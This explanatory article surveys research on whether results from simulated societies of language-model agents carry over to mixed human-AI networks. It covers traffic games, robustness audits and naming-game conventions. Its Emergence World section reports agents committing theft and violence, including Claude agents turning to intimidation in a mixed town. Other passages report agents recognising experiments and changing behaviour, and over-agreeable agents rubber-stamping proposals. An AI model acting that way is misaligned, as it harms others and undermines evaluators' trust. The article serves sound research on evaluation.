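# When findings from agent-only societies transfer to mixed human and AI networks

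## Agent-only societies, mixed networks and what transfer means

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose its next action and then carries it out. Since about 2023, researchers have run groups of these agents as small artificial societies. The agents talk, trade, pass on news and play games over many rounds, and the researchers record what the group as a whole does. An agent-only society is a population made up entirely of AI agents that interact repeatedly. A mixed network also includes people, and the people and agents can influence one another. Examples include a social media platform with automated accounts and a market in which trading programs deal with human traders.

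Agent-only societies are cheap to run and repeatable, and they allow experiments that nobody could run on people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists simulated hurricanes, basic-income policies and the spread of inflammatory messages among the uses so far. But the conclusions are usually meant to apply to a real town or platform. Transfer means that a finding from the closed, simulated setting (the sandbox) also holds once people take part.

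### How an agent society is run

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a single agent as usually having a profile that fixes its identity, a memory that grows as it interacts, and a step in which the model reasons over both before it acts. To make a society, the researcher adds a rule for taking turns and a network that determines which agents can see or address which others.

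The best-known early case is Smallville, a town of 25 agents in the style of the computer game The Sims, described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each agent's profile, or persona, was one paragraph of ordinary English. John Lin's described him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loved his family and had known the old couple next door for a few years. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the agent's first memories.

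Everything the agent then did or observed went into the same time-stamped list. The list soon outgrew what the model could read at once, so the software scored each entry for how recently the agent had used it, how important it was (which the model rated from 1 to 10) and how relevant it was to the present situation. It added the three scores with equal weight and put only the top entries into the prompt. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent entries, and these "reflections" joined the list. At each time step the model wrote a sentence describing what the agent was doing, the software turned the sentence into movement on the map, and any agent close enough to see the action gained a new memory. The network in Smallville therefore depended on who stood near whom. Other researchers fix the network in advance. *An Experimental Method to Study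 Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 25 positions in which each participant read statements only from adjacent positions and from the previous occupant of its own.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the plan to run for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy. Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from others attended, although nobody had scripted the invitations.

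The experiment measured believability. A hundred human judges ranked the agents' answers to interview questions, and the full system beat versions with parts of the memory switched off. Nobody compared the spread of the party invitation with the spread of news in a town of people. The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that makes chat models polite and helpful. They advised designers never to use such agents as a substitute for real human input.

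Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, generalize this worry. They argue that an agent can sound exactly like a voter or a patient while reaching its decisions through the wrong process, and that researchers who see a convincing transcript then trust the simulation too much. They add that much of what groups of people do depends on their surroundings, such as a platform's ranking algorithm or the chance of a fine, and a simulation made only of conversations leaves these out.

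### Two games that recur

Much of the research puts agents into games because a simulated town is hard to score. In a game, every choice has a payoff, and one number can summarize how the group did.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores higher, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game changes the problem, because a player who defects in one round may face retaliation in the next.

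The public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. Four players each get 20 coins and can put any number into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything leaves with 44 (the 20 coins kept and a share of 24), and the others get 24 each. Each coin in the pot is worth 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. People in these games often give more when others have recently given more, which is called conditional cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports the same behaviour in groups with a member labelled as an AI.

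### Stand-in use and participant use

A third game, about commuting, shows why one agent-only result can serve two different purposes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 20 commuters choose between two identical roads every day. The trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of commuters on the chosen road, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. Each day a broadcast named the road that had been emptier the day before and warned that many drivers would probably see the same message and switch to that road.

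In groups made up entirely of GPT agents, nearly all the agents heeded the broadcast warning and avoided the emptier road. They crowded onto the other road and stayed there, and their trips took about 96 minutes on average. Six groups of 20 people who read the same broadcast averaged 62 minutes.

Suppose a city traffic office wants to know how drivers will react to such a warning on a roadside sign, and it runs agents because recruiting drivers is slow. This is stand-in use, in which agents take the place of people to predict what people would do. The office needs to compare the agents' result with what people do in the same situation. Here the agents miss by 34 minutes, so they are poor substitutes for people.

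The other reader is a navigation company whose AI assistants will choose routes for its customers. This is participant use, the study of agents as themselves, to predict what they will do in networks that include people. Evidence that human drivers behave differently doesn't help the company, because its assistants are not meant to resemble drivers. It needs a hybrid experiment, a controlled experiment with people and agents in the same group. Ezaki and colleagues ran that too. With 15 agents and 5 people on the roads, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road that the agents left empty. If real roads worked the same way, the company's customers would be delayed.

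If a society of agents splits into hostile camps, the experiment has not tested whether people would split in the same way, or whether automated accounts will split the people around them. Readers can easily draw either conclusion. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, treat the study of machine behaviour as a necessary complement to the study of human behaviour. On that view, an agent-only society is worth studying even when it resembles no human group, provided that nobody reads it as a forecast about people.

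### Four grades of transfer

Social scientists have long called the general problem external validity, the extent to which a cause-and-effect finding still holds with other people, in other places, with a somewhat different treatment or another way of measuring the result. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* gives a similar definition. An experiment has external validity only with respect to a target that the researcher names. AI adds a further difficulty because the systems change so fast that a finding about one model version may not hold for another, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

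Asking whether a finding transfers is still too coarse, because it can transfer in one respect and fail in another. The weakest useful claim is that the direction transfers, so that whatever raised the outcome in the agent-only society also raises it among people. In the two-road case, even this claim failed for the change from a plain report of yesterday's travel times to the warning. Agent groups went from 73 to 96 minutes, while human groups barely changed, from 62.0 to 61.8. A claim about size is more demanding, because the effect must also be about as large among people.

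Often a decision requires a ranking of options more than either of these. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a simulation in which accuracy labels and blocking certain influential accounts slowed misinformation, while encouraging comments did little. A platform with money for one measure could use that ranking even if every percentage in the simulation were wrong. But the ranking can be wrong too. Li and Tao warn that a small change in a persona's wording, or in how much an agent remembers, can create a difference between two policies that exists only in the simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such results as hypotheses and pre-tests that field experiments have yet to check.

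The last grade is mechanism, which means that the outcome comes about in the same way. A simulation can match the human average without meeting this grade. Twenty commuters who each tossed a coin every day would average 62.0 minutes, the same as the human groups. But some of the people reliably took the emptier road and others reliably avoided it, and these habits persisted from the first half of a session to the second. A simulation made of coin-tossers would predict the wrong result as soon as 15 agents joined, because the coin-tossers would keep tossing while real participants moved to the empty road. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a networked social dilemma: agreement at the group level may be enough to forecast a group total under conditions close to the original experiment, but it does not make the agents good copies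 of individual people.

A result with the right size also has the right direction, but a ranking can be right when all the sizes are wrong, so the grades have no single order. Axtell and Epstein's 1994 scheme for simulations in general does have one. As the blog post *epsteins levels for agent based models performance* summarises it, a model starts as a caricature of reality, then matches group patterns qualitatively, then quantitatively, and finally matches the behaviour of individuals. The scheme has no separate level for ranking options, which is usually the purpose of policy simulations.

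### Three ways in which people change the result

A finding from an agent-only society may change when people join, and *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the reasons into three kinds. The paper starts from the opposite case, human-only groups, and examines what changes when machines join.

Machines act differently from people, and this alone changes the outcome in a mixed network, even if people don't know which members are machines and so don't treat them differently. For instance, a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation in a human network, because people tend to wait for someone else to cooperate first.

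People also cooperate and share less with a partner they know is a bot, and they exploit it more. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment that separated this reaction from the bot's own behaviour. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots drew more cooperation than people did, but they lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with a bot.

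Finally, people act differently towards each other when machines are present. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a case in which people had to coordinate their choices across a network that included bots whose behavior was slightly random. The bots reduced deadlocks between pairs of people who had no direct contact with a bot.

Of the items on this list, an agent-only society contains only the agents' own behaviour and their interactions with one another. Even the agents' own behaviour may change when people join the network. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), AI agents performed clearly better in groups with people than in all-AI groups, whereas people performed about as well in mixed groups as in all-human ones.

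### The outcome as a function of agent share

The agent share *s* is the fraction of a group's members that are AI agents, and *Y*(*s*) is the average outcome of a group with that share, such as a travel time, a rate of cooperation or a degree of consensus. *Y*(0) is the result for people alone, and an agent-only experiment measures only *Y*(1). *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) likewise treats human-only and AI-only networks as the two boundary cases of one framework, with mixed networks in between.

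If both end points are known, it is tempting to draw a straight line between them:

*Y*(*s*) = (1 − *s*) · *Y*(0) + *s* · *Y*(1)

The straight line is correct if the group outcome is a plain average of individual contributions and nobody's contribution depends on who else is in the group. The second condition fails when people treat machines differently, and the first fails in many games. Ezaki and colleagues measured five points on the curve, all under the same warning. The last column gives the straight-line prediction.

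| Agents among 20 commuters | Whole group (minutes) | People | Agents | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 70 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 79 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 87 |
| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 | 96 |

Agents do no measurable harm to the group until they make up more than half of it, and then the mean travel time rises steeply. Part of this pattern follows from the formula for the group's mean travel time in minutes, 60 + 160(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the fraction of commuters who take one of the roads. A small imbalance adds almost no time, while a large one adds a great deal. If people and agents had each kept the habits they showed in unmixed groups, a half-and-half group would have averaged roughly 70 minutes, well below the 79 predicted by a straight line between the two unmixed results. The actual average was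 62, and the remaining gap comes from people changing their behaviour. They took the emptier road about half the time in all-human groups, but 91% of the time with 15 agents present. They did this without knowing the agent share, which they estimated at 63% on average when it was really 25%. The results for the unmixed groups deserve some caution, since Ezaki and colleagues ran those groups at other times and the agents played without the cash bonus that people could earn.

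On the roads, the mixed groups at least stayed close to the range between the two end points, but other mixed groups may not. Gaubert and colleagues had networks of 25 participants pass on and revise statements about whether red meat causes disease, and measured how far apart the opinions were after eight rounds. The score was 0.45 for people alone, 0.36 on average for agents alone, and 0.20 for an even mixture, lower than both. They ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the result only illustrates a possible pattern. In the mathematical model in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024), an intermediate proportion of bots can help cooperation most, because too few cannot get clusters of cooperators started and too many cut the cooperators off from one another. Hemmatian and colleagues expect group performance to rise and fall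 in a similar way as the share of AI grows. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) measured the strength of a group's consensus at several agent shares, a result discussed later with shared conventions.

The point at 100% agents can also move. When Ezaki and colleagues let the same GPT model reason briefly before each choice, agent-only groups under the warning averaged 70 minutes instead of 91.5. Each model and prompt has its own curve, and only a robustness audit, which checks whether a result holds under reasonable changes of prompt, model, memory or network, can show how far the agent-only end of that curve moves.

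## Simulations that change when they are rerun

A finding has to hold in its own simulation before it can transfer to other settings. Language models' outputs are partly random, so researchers usually run a simulation many times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of this randomness, but not the effect of an arbitrary choice that every run shares, such as the layout of the prompt. If a different layout gives a different result, researchers have two agent-only results to compare with people and no obvious reason to prefer either.

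### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice. Their agents played a 10-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The persona told each agent to maximize its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play and stay competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times with different random seeds.

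When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with bullets than with prose. The same switch changed cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the GPT-5.2 cooperation rates as 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullets. Depending on the format, a researcher could report that these agents nearly always cooperate or that they mostly defect.

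The paragraph and the list are not worded identically. The paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, while the list puts it on its own line. But the wording is unlikely to explain the difference in cooperation, because the table contains the same four short phrases as the list, and agents with the table cooperated about 97% of the time. The likely cause is the layout, perhaps together with the table's row labels.

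Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four scripted opponents, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the other player's last move. In these games, the table was the layout whose results differed from the rest. Against the opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with prose. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so a gap of 2 means that the prose agents always cooperated and the table agents always defected. Testing the layouts only on single agents would therefore have raised concerns about the table but not the bullets, even though the bullets caused the damage when agents played each other.

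The follow-up measured how far the switch from prose to bullets moved cooperation in the two situations.

| Model | Average shift against scripted opponents (points) | Shift between two copies of the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 |

In three of the four models, interaction magnified the effect of the layout. This may be because each defection enters the other agent's history and that agent responds to it, so a small initial difference grows over the rounds. In DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect, so its apparent steadiness is specific to games between copies of itself.

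Other choices mattered less. When Ye and colleagues described the same payoffs in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19 points. Changing the format of the game history moved it by at most 6 points. The 75-point swing is a defect if the agents are standing in for people, because nobody expects people to stop cooperating because of a bullet list. It is closer to a finding if the agents represent AI participants in a network, since the operators of real agents lay out their prompts in many different ways.

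### An echo chamber and its settings

Ye and colleagues tested whether simulations less structured than a game are as sensitive by building a social media platform with 100 agents. Each agent had a short biography and a fixed opinion, on a five-point scale, about whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, the active agents read recent posts from their neighbours in the network and chose to post, repost, reply or stay silent.

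An echo chamber here means that agents mostly repost and reply to agents who share their opinion. The main measure, stance assortativity, compares the observed share of such same-opinion interactions with the share that random mixing would produce:

*r* = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

A value of 0 means that opinion makes no difference to who interacts with whom, and 1 means that nobody ever interacts across opinions.

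With GPT-5.2, the shape of the network affected the results a good deal. As Ye and colleagues connected more like-minded agents to each other at the start, *r* rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287. The share of interactions within an opinion group was 46% in the least clustered network and 54% in the other two. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did.

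None of this counts against the simulation, because real networks differ in how clustered they are and theory predicts that clustering feeds echo chambers. The result shows where the claim applies. Ye and colleagues call this kind of simulation setting context-relevant. The layout of a persona has no counterpart in social life, so a conclusion that depends on it is suspect. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues rewrote the agents' profiles from bullets to prose, and *r* fell by 0.194, more than the difference between the least and the most clustered networks in the earlier experiment. The agents took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time but directed about 5 percentage points more of their replies and reposts at agents with other opinions.

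The two papers also disagree about which settings affect *r*, even though the same team produced both and was looking for instability. In the first, doubling the number of posts an agent could see, from 5 to 10, raised *r* by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the larger feed raised *r* by 0.001 and the more active agents raised it by 0.068. The papers used different significance tests, but the choice of test doesn't change the size of the estimates.

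### What an audit varies and what a claim needs

Ye and colleagues developed TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which lists things to change in a robustness audit. It divides a simulation's design into three levels (agent, interaction and system) and has a separate group for changes that affect only how the model interprets that design.

| Level | What it covers | Changes to try |
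|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, the persona, beliefs and reasoning, memory | Another model family; a summary in place of the last few rounds |
| Interaction | Who acts when, who sees what, any intervention | Another turn order; an earlier or later warning from a moderator |
| System | The network, the platform's rules, the make-up of the population | Another feed ranking; more agents; a different balance of opinions |
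| Presentation to the model | Layout, order of instructions, wording, format of the history, who opens | Prose or bullets; "Agent A" or "Alice" |

How much a researcher must test depends on the claim. Ye and colleagues distinguish three strengths of claim. An exploratory probe uses a simulation to suggest a hypothesis, and it needs only enough checking to show that the pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A mechanism claim explains the outcome, for instance by saying that polarization comes from people choosing like-minded contacts, and it requires checks on every part of the design that could produce the same outcome in another way. A policy claim, such as that one moderation rule works better than another, needs the strongest audit because somebody may act on it. Claims also need more testing when the simulation is open-ended or deals with a subject like public health.

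By this standard, Ye and colleagues' simulations support rather little. They classify the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as "implementation-sensitive", meaning it depends on choices that should not matter. In their first paper, they accept the claim that an echo chamber forms, but only for some network structures. After the second round of tests, they call that claim inconclusive because they had measured changes in the echo chamber's strength without fixing in advance how much clustering counts as one.

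The obvious objection is the number of simulations required. TRAILS has 13 dimensions, one of which is the model. Testing every combination of two options for each of the other 12, with four models and 30 runs each, would take 491,520 simulations. Changing one dimension at a time from a baseline would take 1,560, but would miss effects that appear only when two dimensions change together. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the dimensions most likely to produce the claimed result by accident, and listing the ones left untested.

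### Agents that recognize the experiment

A simulation's result can stay the same under every change of layout and still come from the prompt, if all the prompts tell the agents how to behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines this problem across the published literature. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should differ from one another (profile), respond to what other agents did (interaction) and carry a changing memory from round to round (memory). The prompt should not ask for the behaviour under study (minimal control), and the agents should not be able to work out the purpose of the experiment (unawareness). Researchers should compare the outcome with data about real people, not only with an idealized mathematical model (realism).

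The September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It finds that 91.1% of the studies break at least one principle and that 14, or 2.4%, satisfy all six. Among studies that gave enough information to judge, between 83% and 93% complied with the principles of profile, interaction and memory, compared with 47% for minimal control, 38% for unawareness and 36% for realism.

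To measure unawareness, the researchers gave the studies' instructions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify each experiment and its expected result. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. They did so in about 84% of cases for games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which are the easiest experiments to score, and in about 25% for open-ended agent societies. In an earlier pilot, older models identified the purpose in 50.8% of cases, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve. However, the pilot covered only 39 papers, and they may have been harder to guess.

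These counts are less precise than their decimals suggest, because language models did most of the screening and judging. The models agreed only moderately with human judges on whether a prompt steers its agents too much, with an average kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They tended to treat ordinary personality descriptions as steering. A model that can name an experiment when asked may also not use that information while playing, so reruns are needed to check whether it does.

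### Five published results, run again

The PIMMUR researchers repaired and reran five studies. They chose studies that had complete public code and broke at least one of the two rules on steering and awareness, so the five are not a random sample of the field.

The clearest case of steering was in a simulation of fake news, where the original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. With that instruction, 56% of agents ended up believing the false story, compared with 33% without it. Rewording both prompts narrowed the gap to 16 points. When the falsehood was scientific, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, in nearly all the groups without the instruction every agent disbelieved it within five rounds.

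Awareness of the experiment mattered most in a study of social balance, the theory that groups of three drift towards stable patterns of friendship and enmity, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt listed every relationship and asked agents to update their own, and 61% of the groups ended up balanced. In the rerun, agents had to infer from conversation who liked whom, and 34% of the groups ended up balanced. When the researchers introduced the repairs step by step, real interaction alone barely changed the share of balanced groups, and hiding the experiment's purpose lowered it most. Agents in the original version often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the repaired version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically noticed the tension and stayed friends with both. This is good evidence that recognizing an experiment affects how models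 behave.

The other three results went different ways:

- In a game of telephone, 15 agents passed a message down a line. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. Without that line, the message lost its meaning faster, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish its decay from that of a message whose carriers had orders to be inaccurate. With a *p*-value of 0.079, though, a difference between those two groups remains quite possible.
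- In a study of herd behaviour, agents read how many others had chosen each answer. The rerun replaced the tally with a round-table discussion. The odds that an agent would switch its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the tally, and in some set-ups the herd effect vanished from the discussions.
- In a study of network growth, new agents chose friends after seeing how many friends everybody had, and a few agents became far better connected than the rest. The same lopsided pattern appeared when agents got to know each other by talking. This result held up, though in a network of 300 agents and not the original 2,500.

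Judging by the paper's numbers, effects more often shrink than vanish or reverse, the two outcomes described in its summary. The telephone game comes closest to a reversal, since messages stay intact in the original simulation but decay in the rerun.

The reruns show where the original results came from, and in the fake news study a large part came from the researchers' instruction to show confirmation bias. They don't show that the repaired versions are more like people. Replacing a tally with a conversation removes a flaw but also changes the treatment, and people do sometimes see tallies, such as likes on a post. Real people also show confirmation bias, so an agent that loses it when the instruction is removed may well be a worse stand-in than one that followed the instruction.

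### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* is the most widely discussed example in conversations about safety. Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI for businesses, set up five copies of a town with ten agents each and let them run for 15 days. The towns differed only in the model behind the agents. The agents had jobs such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. They could vote on laws at the town hall, and they had to keep earning energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents commit them anyway.

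| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| A mixture | 352 | Seven of the ten died |

Some towns with little crime still had other problems. The GPT-5 mini agents behaved well but died because they neglected the tasks they needed to do to survive. The Claude agents approved 98% of the proposals they voted on, which Emergence AI itself calls a rubber stamp.

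In the mixed town, agents running on Claude turned to intimidation and theft, though they had committed no crimes when they lived only with each other. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the same experiment, concludes that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. If that is right, testing a model's safety on its own or among copies of itself can miss behaviour that appears when it interacts with other models.

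The numbers are more trustworthy if they recurred when the simulations were rerun. Fortune (2026) described the project as five 15-day simulations. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times", but doesn't say how many, and that the published figures come from one representative run. It also says that the numbers varied between runs while the general character of each town stayed the same. That makes the contrast between 0 crimes and 683 fairly believable, but it doesn't show whether the difference between 352 and 683 is larger than the difference between two runs of the same town would be.

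The comparison between mixed and unmixed towns needs the most care. Emergence AI suggests that variety may have reduced the violence, since the mixed town had fewer crimes than the Gemini town. But the mixed town had more crimes than the average of 217 across the four single-model towns, even though most of its agents died. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, as the company proposes, but they may equally have been defending themselves or competing for energy that others had taken. Emergence AI does not present its observations as causal claims. It also used one set of roles and rules throughout, and given the bullet-list result, the towns might rank differently if the prompt were reworded.

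### The dispute over validation

Researchers who simulated societies with hand-written rules, a practice called agent-based modelling, already struggled to show that their models matched reality. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg review how language models affect that problem in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, published in 2026. They accept that the new agents can behave more realistically. But, as Ye and colleagues summarize the review, language models add new uncertainties because nobody can fully inspect their reasoning, they carry cultural biases and the effects of safety training, and they react to small changes in a prompt. Larooij and Törnberg also found that many studies rely on whether the agents seem believable, which is the kind of evidence Smallville offered.

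In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues defend these simulations. They acknowledge the failures and sort them into five problems they consider solvable. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some social groups, favour answers that please the questioner, reach humanlike answers through processes unlike human thinking, and become less accurate in unfamiliar situations. Their proposed remedies include putting much more background detail in the prompt and training models further on social science data. In the meantime, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies.

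The two sides are therefore close to agreement on how simulations should be used now. A stricter view would permanently limit simulations to generating hypotheses, because agents are not people, however stable the results. Ye and colleagues take that objection seriously, but reply that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, so the practical choice is between audited and unaudited ones. They argue that a result that survives changes of prompt, design and model deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though less than evidence from people. They also respond to the point that every method is sensitive to something, saying that other fields have developed routine checks for their own weaknesses, while simulation research has barely begun to do so.

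Researchers disagree about whether better models will help. Anthis and colleagues expect wider use to become possible as models improve. That is reasonable for problems such as too little variety, which better training might fix. It looks less promising for awareness, because a model that knows more social science recognizes more experiments. The PIMMUR paper suggests building simulations on models trained only on historical texts, which cannot have read about later experiments.

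## Shared conventions as the share of agents rises

A convention is something everyone in a group does because the others do it, although a different choice would have worked as well. People could have called unwanted email something other than "spam", but once most people used that word, anyone who preferred another was harder to understand. Researchers have studied how conventions form in groups of people, groups of language-model agents and mixed groups. They used closely related games each time, so a finding can be traced from agent-only groups to mixed networks.

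### The naming game among people

In the naming game, members of a group try to give the same name to the same thing. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran it online with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people. Each round had four steps:

1. The software picked two people who were linked in the network and showed both the same photograph of a face.
2. Each typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice.
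3. If the names matched, each earned 50 cents. If they differed, each lost 25 cents, though nobody could go into debt.
4. Each saw the other's name and their own running total, and then moved on to another partner.

The face stayed the same throughout. Players didn't know how many people were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. If a fraction *x* of a player's possible partners use a name, choosing it earns 0.50*x* − 0.25(1 − *x*) dollars on average. The best choice is therefore the name the next partner is most likely to say, and all names are equally good once everybody uses the same one.

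The outcome depended on who could meet whom. When anyone could meet anyone, every group settled on a single name, and the groups of 24 did so between rounds 20 and 22. When each person had only four fixed neighbours, no group settled on one name in the time available. Small factions formed around different names, and the most popular name reached about a third of the group on average. People quickly agreed with their fixed neighbours because they met them repeatedly, but these local agreements then blocked agreement across the whole group.

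Centola and Baronchelli repeated the game with a list of ten names, in a different order for each person, to rule out the possibility that some names had won because they were already popular. The results were the same.

### The same game among agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) ran the game with populations of 24 agents that all used the same model. The agents chose from ten letters, which the software reshuffled for every agent in every round. An agent earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds and described a game against one other player, without mentioning a population.

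Populations built on each of four models (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached agreement, and all but those built on the oldest model did so by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. Well-mixed groups of people and of agents therefore both reach agreement, and at similar speeds.

But some letters became the convention far more often than others, partly because agents can prefer certain letters from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A immediately. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found a less obvious cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M.

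In the first round, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, which is consistent with tossing a coin. After a match they almost always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's. Choices were still balanced in the second round, but M's share rose to 56.3% in the third. Almost four fifths of this tilt towards M came from agents that had failed to match in both earlier rounds. Those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The tilt then grows because, as more agents play M, more of them match on M and repeat it.

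Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Testing single agents with no history would not detect it, just as tests against scripted opponents missed the harm done by the bullet-list personas. The bias may also get stronger as the population grows. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a later experiment by Flint and colleagues with eleven pairs of words and four models, in which repeated runs all produced the same convention once the population was large enough. The standard mathematical model does not favour any word unless a researcher adds a preference, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) does by making agents that know both words prefer one of them.

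### Memorized results and shared preferences

The agents may have agreed because their training data described games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified the game as a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code favours agreement, because after a match it cuts an agent's list of words to the one that matched.

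In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues say that this rule is a standard part of the game and argue that an agent can't tell which letter will win just by recognizing the game. Every model they questioned answered as if it faced a single opponent. If agents had followed the strategy in those answers and kept using their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed.

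That is a good answer on which letter wins, but a weaker one on why the agents agree at all. Agents that repeat successes and copy their partner after failures would probably reach agreement in a small, well-mixed population, wherever they learned to do this. For participant use, where they learned it hardly matters, since agents in a real network have the same training. It matters more for stand-in use, because the agents may be reproducing a published result about people.

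Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found another hidden source of agreement. In this version of the game, 12 small open-weight models chose from ten names, and 10 of the models usually formed a convention. In five of them, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 encounters, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the names in the same order.

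When each agent saw the names in its own order, these five models took between 75 and 129 encounters to reach a convention, up from 50, the earliest point at which the software could register one. The agents in each population still settled on the same name, and did so much faster than the simple mathematical players, which needed a median of 2,076 encounters. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents share a preference among the names themselves and negotiate only when that preference isn't enough. The agents therefore resemble people more in the outcome they reach than in how they reach it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists, so the effect of list order doesn't apply to their result.

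### How large a minority overturns a convention

A committed minority can replace an established convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, let ten groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name, and then added confederates who always used a different one. When confederates made up 25% to 31% of the group, most of the other people adopted the new name. When they made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the others were using it at the end. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

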